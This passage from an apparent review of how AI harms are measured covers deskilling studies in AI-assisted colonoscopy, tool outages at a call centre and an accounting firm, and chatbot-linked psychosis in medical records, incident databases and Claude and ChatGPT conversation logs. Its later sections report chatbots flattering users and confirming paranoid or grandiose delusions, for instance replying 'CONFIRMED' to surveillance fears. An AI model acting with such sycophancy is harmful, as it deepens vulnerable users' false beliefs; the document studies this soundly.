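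The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the detector arrived and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after installation, while doctors were getting used to the detector. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before the detector arrived and 145 of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds ratio, adjusted for patients' age and sex, was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

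A real fall of that size would matter, because patients are better protected from bowel cancer when their doctors find adenomas more often. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the detector become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors using such a detector moved their eyes less, perhaps because they were waiting for it to point something out.

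But the patients may have changed as well as the doctors. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who are more likely to have adenomas. When the researchers adjusted for age, they only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for the examination.

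Detection was also puzzlingly low with AI switched on. Doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Yet in 20 earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Perhaps the later Polish patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that AI had already made the doctors in those trials worse at working without it, so the trials exaggerated its benefit. The Polish data show how this could happen. Someone who compared only the results with and without AI after it was introduced would have credited it with a gain of 2.9 points, although both detection rates were lower than before.

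The fall was also uneven. The five women doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been about 2 percentage points instead of 6. The women may have had a lucky autumn, since unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (*regression to the mean*). Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the two centres that started highest and fell furthest. This could explain whose rates fell most, but it explains the overall fall less well, because detection dropped at all four centres and the researchers had not picked them because they had had a good autumn.

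Lenharo wrote that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". Three of the researchers were more cautious, calling their work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about the study. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with a reliable detector may put less effort into spotting growths and more into examining the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. That shift would be harmless as long as hospitals made sure doctors could still manage when the detector failed.

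### The Norwegian study

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the two studies do not come from rival groups. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six of the doctors were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted how often doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 mm across.

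| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Between the first and last phases, there was no clear gain or loss once the analysis took account of which doctor did each procedure (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The unadjusted average was still higher in the last phase than in the first, but three of the seven doctors, who had found relatively few polyps from the start, did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase. That average therefore came mostly from doctors who had always found more.

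These doctors were also still learning. Their last-phase procedures came, on average, almost two years after their first procedure in the study, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials and finds that AI helps such doctors while they use it. It identifies how they later perform without AI as the priority question for research.

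### What the Norwegian result rules out

The experienced doctors are the ones to compare with those in Poland. Their detection rate fell by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The interval runs from a fall of about 4.9 points to a rise of about 2.7, and the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). This rules out a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 6 points, or an odds ratio of 0.69, but not a loss of 2 to 4 points.

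One study found a significant loss and the other did not, but they don't clearly contradict each other. The Polish interval includes losses as small as 1.6 points, so if we ignore that the two studies counted different growths, a true loss of anywhere between 1.6 and 4.9 points would be compatible with both. The 4.9-point gap between their estimates could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −1 to 11.

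The small fall in the Norwegian detection rate may have come from a change in the mix of patients rather than from the doctors. Patients returning for a check after earlier polyps or cancer fell from 11.4% of the experienced doctors' patients in the first phase to 8.0% in the last, while the share with symptoms grew. Doctors found polyps in about half of the returning patients and about a quarter of those with symptoms. That shift alone would lower the detection rate by roughly 0.8 percentage points.

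### Why the results might differ

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian clinics had removed it completely. Doctors who switch back and forth may keep waiting for a prompt that doesn't come, and may recover once they know there won't be one. If so, the Polish doctors had a bad habit rather than a lasting loss of skill.

A third study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. These doctors also worked both with and without AI, but their detection rate without it did not decline over three years, and it improved among those who had started with a rate of at least 25%.

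| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, six of them experienced | No beginners |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443 without AI | 5,013 with and without AI | 4,712, half of them with AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | On days when it was off | Before it arrived and after it had gone | In rooms that did not have it |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size | Any polyp of at least 5 mm | An adenoma of any size |
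| Detection without AI | Fell | No significant change | Did not decline |

Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, though, which could mask a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the Japanese results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but this is wrong because the Polish study had no inexperienced doctors.

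The studies also counted different things, which may matter more. If AI makes doctors careless mainly about tiny growths, the Polish study could detect the effect and the Norwegian one would miss much of it. The Polish data fit this idea, since the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). A drop in detection confined to tiny growths would also harm patients less than you would expect from the headline figure.

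The Japanese study looks less reassuring on invasive cancer detection. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in patients examined without AI as in those examined with it, and suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. That would be a harm from using AI rather than a loss of skill. The researchers also matched the two groups of patients instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may still have differed.

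The timing could also have affected the results. The first Polish period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) lists season among the rival explanations, along with longer-term trends and changes in the patients. In Norway all the doctors went through the three phases in the same order, so anything that improved over time could have offset a loss.

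The experienced Norwegian doctors may not have relied on the AI in the first place. It didn't raise their detection rate while it was on, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If they paid little attention to it, they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

A fairer test would have hospitals adopt AI in random order and compare those that had it with those still waiting. A change in national screening or a bad winter would then affect both groups. Budzyń and colleagues also call for randomised trials, in which doctors would switch between working with and without AI.

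### How many colonoscopies a study needs

Small losses are hard to detect because detection rates vary by chance. For two periods with the same number of procedures, the number needed in each is approximately:

procedures per period ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the part in square brackets is 0.203 + 0.174, or 0.377, and the squared difference is 0.0036, which gives about 820 procedures per period. Smaller losses need far more:

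| True fall from 28.4% | Procedures needed per period |
|---|---|
| 6 points | about 820 |
| 3 points | about 3,400 |
| 2 points | about 7,800 |

By the same reasoning, the Polish study had about a 75% chance of detecting a 6-point fall. The Norwegian study's experienced doctors did just over 1,000 procedures in each phase, enough for an 89% chance of detecting a 6-point fall but only about an 18% chance of detecting a 2-point fall. Pedersen and colleagues had planned for at least 688 procedures per phase in each experience group, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The formula gives about 1,370 per phase, so the original plan had an 80% chance of detecting that rise only if they combined the two groups.

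These figures treat each procedure as independent, but procedures by the same doctor are related. Among the six experienced Norwegian doctors, three found fewer polyps after AI and three found more, with changes ranging from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 13. Much of that variation is chance, but some doctors may really be more affected than others. If the true changes vary between doctors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average change across six doctors has a standard error of at least about 2 points (5 ÷ √6), however many procedures they do. Adding this uncertainty would move the lower end of the Norwegian interval from −4.9 to nearly −7 points, so the study would no longer exclude a loss as large as the Polish estimate. Under the same assumption, reliably detecting a 2-point loss would take about 50 doctors even if each did thousands of procedures, and few hospitals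 could run such a study alone.

### Radiologists and pilots

Of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review of AI and doctors' diagnoses, only the Polish one measured how well doctors worked without AI after using it routinely. Sánchez rates its result as a "signal", meaning it suggests a hypothesis but is open to other explanations. Other professions have even less direct evidence.

Radiology has much bigger studies, but they measure the effect of AI while radiologists are using it. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. That is good evidence that AI helps them find cancers, but it doesn't show how well they would do without it afterwards.

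Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors got worse at finding breast cancer on scans when they expected AI support. In their reply to the letters, they cite research in which heavy automation weakened airline pilots' manual skills. These findings make the Polish result more plausible, but they don't show that it was a real loss of skill rather than a change in the patients.

### When the AI stops working

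When a tool becomes unavailable for reasons unrelated to its users' skill, the outage works as a natural test, because nobody chooses to go without the tool and the weakest users can't opt out. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, used outages this way to study customer support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies. The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and one happened because an engineer's test crashed the system.

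When the assistant was working, it shortened customer conversations by about 10–15% almost from the start. During outages, agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they got it, but agents who had used it for three months were. The improvement appeared in agents who had followed its suggestions closely and not in those who had often ignored them, which supports the idea that agents had learned from the suggestions. The US National Bureau of Economic Research, in its summary *The Economics of Generative AI*, takes the outages as evidence that the system did not deskill the workforce.

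That conclusion is reasonable for the average agent over a few months. But outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers who called during an outage may have had different problems. Shorter conversations also aren't always better. The most skilled agents showed small declines in quality while using the assistant, and beginners' gains could hide a loss among these agents in the average.

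*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports a less happy result at an IT services company in Finland, where accountants had used a specialised program for over ten years. The program, which was not AI, calculated depreciation (the yearly loss in value of things like machines) and filled in the tax forms. This work is difficult in Finland because the figures for the accounts and the tax office can differ. In 2015 the company replaced the program with a general accounting system that left much of this work to the staff.

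Nobody had any reason to suspect a problem while the old program worked. But the accountants did not know everything it did for them, so they couldn't say what the new system needed. The company even turned down a feature it considered a luxury, which would have allocated the differences between the two sets of figures, as the old program had done automatically. Staff noticed the omission only a year or more later, when the balance sheet did not add up. They also found several times that they no longer knew how to calculate or report depreciation.

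This is a vivid example of a hidden loss, but the evidence comes from very few people. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, only three of whom had used both systems. One of the three had never done the work by hand and so had no skill to lose. Nobody had tested the accountants before the program arrived, and the study relied on what they remembered.

The results may differ from those at the call centre because the support agents could read every suggestion, while the accounting program did its calculations out of sight. The program included explanations of its methods, but the accountants rarely opened them. They had also relied on it for more than a decade, compared with a few months for the agents.

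The accountants did recover. They studied the regulations, copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and checked their new calculations against its past results. They also wrote manuals for one another, took courses and paid the program's makers for help with the hardest cases. Their manager disliked the change but thought the staff now understood the work better and would be more likely to notice if software got a figure wrong. The loss was largely reversible, at least while the accountants could still consult the old program's records and its makers.

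## Medical records, incident reports and chatbot logs

Hospitals, newspapers and AI companies keep records that researchers can search for signs of harm without organising a trial. But a harm appears in these records only if someone noticed it and wrote it down, or if a computer can recognise it in a conversation. Psychosis linked to chatbots shows why this limit matters, because doctors have gone from collecting a few anecdotes to counting cases.

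Someone with psychosis loses touch with reality. They may hear voices or have delusions, which are firmly held false beliefs, such as believing that the television is sending them messages. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of chatbot users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point.

### The first cases

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who became psychotic for the first time while using a chatbot. She had also been taking stimulants and sleeping too little, and either can bring on psychosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who had not slept for a week and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which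 a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, and her doctors had to look for a physical illness.

Reports like these show in detail how a chatbot might make someone worse, but there are usually other possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests that the chatbot reinforced the patient's delusions but was not the main cause of the illness. Delusions also tend to feature the technology of the day. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed that radio or television was sending them messages. A patient with a delusion about AI might therefore have had much the same delusion about something else if AI did not exist.

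Doctors' impressions of how common the problem is also differ. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, read about "AI psychosis" in the news and expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, but it never came, according to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee did see more patients with delusions about AI, so they decided to count them.

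### Searching the records of 215,712 patients

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched Vanderbilt's notes on 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. A computer picked out notes containing words related to AI, and the researchers kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. They then read the notes and threw out accidental matches, which left 73 patients in three groups:

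| What the notes described | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that made psychosis worse ("AI psychosis") | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Harmless use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The 28 cases of AI psychosis were 0.013% of the patients, or about 1 in 7,700. Even if clinicians had recorded every case perfectly, the confidence interval would run from about 0.009% to 0.019% because of chance alone.

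The researchers also judged that in 18 of the 28 cases (64%) the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse by agreeing with distorted ideas. In six cases the AI had become the subject of the delusion. A chatbot seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. Most of the 28 people had a psychiatric history, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication.

Most patients were in their first episode, but the chatbot could still have mostly worsened existing symptoms, because psychosis often develops for some time before anyone treats it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, so they might well turn to a chatbot. Alternatively, clinicians may ask new patients more questions about their lives, and so hear about chatbots more often. The records don't show which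 explanation is right.

The percentage also depends heavily on whom the researchers count. Most people in mental health care have conditions such as depression or anxiety, and the researchers would not have counted them as cases however badly a chatbot had affected them. If one in 20 of the 215,712 patients had a psychotic disorder, for example, the 28 cases would be about 0.26% of that group, 20 times the published rate.

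### How a Danish count compares

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2025) describes a similar search in Denmark. The researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. After reading the notes, they judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, or 0.07% of those whose records they searched.

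That is five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish researchers counted more kinds of harm, including suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Only 11 of the 38 had worsened delusions. That is 0.02% of all the patients, close enough to Vanderbilt's 0.013% that the difference could be due to chance. The two searches therefore found fairly similar rates of clinicians recording that a chatbot worsened someone's delusions, though both could still be far from the rate at which it happened.

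### Why the count may be too low

Clinicians mostly did not ask about chatbots. In Denmark, their notes mentioned chatbots for only 126 of nearly 54,000 patients (about 0.2%). Yet in a Dutch survey cited in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 38% of 771 adults with a present or past mental health condition said they had talked to generative AI about psychological complaints. The notes and the survey cover different people and years, but a gap that large means most chatbot use never appeared in the notes.

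The true number of harmed patients isn't necessarily 100 times higher. A clinician is more likely to write about a chatbot that told a patient he was a prophet than about one that suggested a recipe, so most of the unrecorded use may be harmless. But some of it is surely harmful. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that patients sometimes admit to using a chatbot without revealing what they told it. The doctors treating the 13-year-old in London learned about her messages only because her parents had looked at her phone. People who never sought treatment don't appear in the records.

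The count could also be too high, because a note that chatbot use worsened a psychosis is a judgement about cause. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, a psychiatrist describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers at the start of a manic episode, though the showers don't cause the mania. Similarly, people who are becoming psychotic may start using chatbots more and tell them about delusions they would have had anyway. The raters at Vanderbilt, who had only the notes, disagreed about roughly one patient in seven.

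Several of these researchers want clinicians to ask about chatbots routinely. That would give a better count, but recorded cases would also jump, even if no more patients were coming to harm. Søren Østergaard, who led the Danish research, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the increase he observed was probably due to greater awareness among staff. A clinic could avoid a misleading trend by asking every new patient the same questions from a fixed date and leaving earlier records out of its comparisons. The psychiatrist in UCSF Magazine is developing a suitable questionnaire, with questions such as whether patients can still complete tasks without a chatbot.

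### Does the timing point to GPT-4o?

Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The model became known for *sycophancy*, or flattering users and agreeing with them. A sycophantic chatbot could plausibly make delusions worse, and Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o handled long conversations with delusional users particularly badly. But they say their study cannot establish that GPT-4o caused the cases.

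About 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release. If cases had occurred at a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 would have fallen in those months. The actual number was 24, which is more than chance would easily explain. But many more people were using chatbots by then. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 5% of 428 American students surveyed in early 2024 had sought mental health support from a chatbot, while later surveys of American adults found 24% and 35%. The groups differ, so these figures don't measure the growth exactly. If Vanderbilt's patients used chatbots four times as much on average after the release, we would expect about 24 of the 28 cases to come afterwards even if GPT-4o was no worse than earlier models.

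Clinicians were also hearing more about AI psychosis in the later months, which would have made them more likely to record it. The notes mentioned ChatGPT by name in only 15 of the 28 cases, and a case after the release did not necessarily involve GPT-4o. A better test would compare patients who used different models in the same month, since the news and the number of users would then affect both groups. Researchers would need to know which model each patient used, and medical notes rarely include this.

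### What incident databases record

The Danish study also has an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, which groups news articles about the same event. The entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), lists the industry (healthcare), the people affected (consumers), the type of harm (psychological) and the AI system's purpose. It also labels the study an "incident", meaning harm has happened, rather than a "hazard", meaning harm could happen.

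According to the explanation for that label, which an AI system wrote, using chatbots "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions". The Danish researchers stressed that they had not shown a direct causal link. The entry's summary mentions the 54,000 patients but not the 38 who may have come to harm, so a reader could easily think the problem was a thousand times more common than the researchers found.

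A bigger problem is that the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of people affected. All 38 patients share one entry, while a single lawsuit could also have its own. The patients' entry is dated February 2026, when newspapers covered the study, although they had got worse at different times before then. A graph of entries by month would therefore mostly show when journalists covered the subject. The entry also leaves out how many people used chatbots without being harmed, which is needed to calculate a rate.

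Some harms never appear in incident databases. UCSF Magazine describes a woman who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day. Each time, it sensibly tells her that the ache sounds normal and lists symptoms that would be more serious. The repeated reassurance may be making her anxiety worse, but there is no wrong answer for a journalist to report. Even if a public registry let people report digital harms themselves, she would have to realise that something was wrong before she could report it. Incident databases can show what kinds of harm occur, but a lack of entries about a gradual harm is almost no evidence that the harm is absent.

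### One and a half million Claude conversations

AI companies can look for harms without waiting for anyone to report them, because they have records of users' conversations. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with its chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation might lead to situational disempowerment, in which users come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values.

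The researchers first used a small Claude model to discard conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three problems, and described what had happened in them. A program then grouped similar descriptions so that the researchers could read about common patterns without looking through people's private chats.

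In one pattern, users suspected that relatives or intelligence services were following them, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, users asked what to write to someone they were attracted to, sent what Claude wrote, and immediately asked for the next message.

The model rated 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential for false beliefs. It detected signs of severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis, in about 1 in 300. Someone in a crisis may get good advice, so these users were not necessarily being harmed. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development.

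### Potential harm and actual harm

These percentages measure how a conversation could affect someone, whether or not it did. Sharma and colleagues compare this with seeing a doctor, who controls which medicines a patient can get and knows far more about the illness. A doctor could use that position to mislead the patient, but most don't. Similarly, someone might ask Claude whether to leave her husband, get a confident answer and ignore it.

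The definitions are also broad. "Severe" potential for false beliefs includes a chatbot confirming a delusion, but also one making up information, which many users would spot. Regularly asking "what should I do" about significant decisions can be enough for a "moderate" rating on actions, though many people ask a sister or a close friend the same thing. So the 8% figure does not mean that Claude harms 8% of the people who ask it about relationships.

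Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually happened. For false beliefs, a sign might be that a user had ended a relationship because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had supported. For actions, it was often regret, as when people sent a message written by Claude and came back to say "it wasn't me". They found signs of harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgements.

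The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because many people who regret a message will never tell the chatbot. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept them, so they saw nothing to regret. That reasoning seems right, but the AI model can also flag harm where there was none, and because such harm is rare, even a few of these errors would inflate the figures considerably.

### When most of the flags are false

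Suppose that 76 of every 100,000 conversations have severe potential for false beliefs. A classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag about 68 conversations correctly and about 100 of the other 99,924 wrongly, so only 41% of the 168 flagged conversations are true cases. Anyone who counted every flag as a true case would think the problem was more than twice as common as it is.

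The result depends almost entirely on how often the classifier wrongly flags a harmless conversation:

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | 999 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 68 | 100 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 68 | 10 | 87% |

The same thing happens when doctors screen people without symptoms for a rare disease. Most of those who test positive may be healthy, even if the test is very accurate.

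For Claude, the model flagged 76 in 100,000 conversations, and nobody knows how many of those were true cases. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless conversations, about 50 of the 76 would be false. The researchers compared its ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level of each other. But a program that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The check doesn't measure how often the model called a harmless conversation severe. The analysis may also have missed true cases, because its first step discarded roughly 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

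With 1.5 million conversations, chance adds very little uncertainty (the interval is about 0.072% to 0.080%), but that precision can be misleading because the interval doesn't account for wrongly flagged conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates. Their comparisons between topics are more trustworthy, because a false flag rate of 0.05% could not raise a topic's rate from under 1% to 8%. Even so, the model may be less accurate at judging conversations about marriage than conversations about spreadsheets.

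### The rise in 2025

Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a while, so the researchers could not use them to look for a trend. Instead, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025. Signs of actual harm also rose that summer, but fell towards the end of the year.

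The rise began at about the time Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The models are unlikely to be the only cause, because the increase took several months, and an effect from them alone should have shown up quickly once people were using them. Users also moved towards more personal topics, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rates rose within those topics too.

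The people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 50 with worrying potential and 500 that they rate to complain about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the mistakes, and so the complaints, there will be 750 ratings. The same 50 conversations will then make up 6.7% of them instead of 5%, although nothing has got worse. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which of these explanations is right, and they expect that several are.

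### Why users liked the flagged conversations

Users gave potentially disempowering conversations above-average ratings. Where there were signs of actual harm, users who had taken on false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, but those who had acted against their values rated theirs well below average. This difference makes sense because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, while people who believe in a conspiracy think Claude has helped them see the truth. A company that used ratings to look for harm would therefore miss the users who had taken on false beliefs.

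Ratings also matter because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. If users reward flattery, training could produce more of it. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a *preference model*, a program that scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave Claude 360 prompts written to draw out disempowering answers, had it write up to 32 answers to each, and picked the one the preference model scored highest. Picking answers this way hardly changed the proportion that were disempowering. So this preference model wouldn't make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it either.

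### What a single conversation cannot show

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone was getting worse from week to week. The woman who asks about the same ache 20 times a day might produce 20 conversations, each harmless on its own.

A study led by Jared Moore at Stanford University gives an idea of how much this leaves out. Its researchers collected the chat histories of 19 people who said that chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, had harmed them psychologically. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 conversations and more than 20,000 messages per person. Anyone who saw only one of a person's conversations could easily miss how that person's beliefs had changed.

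The Stanford researchers found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. But they chose these 19 people for having reported harm, so the study can't show how often chatbots cause it. To tell whether sycophancy was the reason, someone would also have to measure how sycophantic chatbots are with people who come to no harm. If that rate is also 70%, something else must explain why these 19 were harmed.

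The Claude study is also limited to one company's chatbot, and other chatbots behave differently and attract different people. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship would probably have much higher rates.

### OpenAI's figures on distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people are in more than one of these groups. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is more than a million people.

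Bergson and colleagues write that their own estimate of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's. It is hard to see how, because the two figures measure different things:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt records | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened, over 40 months | 0.013% |
| Danish records | Patients whom chatbot use might have harmed in any way | 0.07% |
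| Claude conversations | Conversations with severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, in one week | 0.07% |

Three of these rates are almost the same by coincidence. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% counts everyone who seemed unwell, so it has to be compared with a base rate. About 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is nearly five times OpenAI's figure, and many others have bipolar disorder. OpenAI could therefore have found 0.07% even if its chatbot had never made anyone worse. The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe for these people.

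A weekly figure also doesn't show how long the signs last. Over a year, 0.07% of users would be affected if the same people showed signs every week, and about 3.6% if different people did each week. This matters a lot for a gradual harm, because a small group that is unwell all year is a different problem from a large group that has one bad week. OpenAI could find out which is closer to the truth by following the same accounts over time.

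OpenAI acknowledges that its classifiers produce false positives, and that small changes in how it measures something so rare can greatly affect the results. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable with these, so a lower rate next year might reflect a change in definitions. In the same announcement, OpenAI says that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, though the clinicians who judged the responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The reduction is a measure of the chatbot's behavior and doesn't show whether users are better off.

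### Linking conversations to how people feel

Companies learn more from chatbot logs when they also ask users how they are doing. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a program to search more than three million conversations for signs of emotion and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a large share of the most emotional conversations, so an average across all users would be a poor guide to the people most likely to be affected.

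The researchers also ran a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. Those who used it most reported more signs of emotional dependence on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT, such as text or voice, but participants chose how long to use it. So it is unclear whether heavy use led to dependence or dependence led to heavy use, and the surveys on AI friends and loneliness left the same kind of uncertainty. To test whether heavy use causes dependence, researchers would also have to assign the amount of use at random.

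### Who can study the logs

AI companies have by far the best access to chatbot logs. They can search millions of conversations and know which model produced each answer, information the Vanderbilt researchers lacked. But they also decide what to look for and what to publish, and they have a stake in the results. Anthropic did publish the finding that users prefer potentially disempowering conversations, even though it reflects poorly on its product. Still, outsiders can't check the ratings against the original conversations, and they won't hear about analyses that a company chose not to release.

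Companies have good reason not to open their chatbot logs to everyone, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. But they could let outsiders check their methods without revealing private chats. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave to the AI model that classified conversations, so another company could run the same analysis on its own chatbot. It would help even more if independent experts rated a few thousand conversations from users who had consented, including many that the model considered harmless. This would show how often the model is wrong and how many of its flags are correct.

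Most outside researchers have to ask users for their conversations, as the Stanford team did. Courts can order a company to hand over logs in a lawsuit, but people sue because they believe they were harmed, so those logs can't be used to estimate the rate of harm either.

The psychiatrist interviewed in UCSF Magazine is trying a more promising approach. His group at the University of California, San Francisco, is inviting patients at its clinics to share their chatbot conversations, which it will compare with what doctors know about the patients' mental health. That could show whether someone's symptoms began before or after heavy chatbot use, which neither medical notes nor anonymous logs can do well. But the group can only study patients who agree to take part, and people who believe someone is spying on them may be the least willing to share their messages.

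## Population statistics on jobs, writing and test scores

National statistics cover almost everyone, including people who would never show a researcher their chats. But they seldom record who uses AI, so researchers can't use them to link a worrying trend directly to AI. Instead, they compare groups that AI could affect a lot with groups it could hardly affect.

### How to tie a trend to AI

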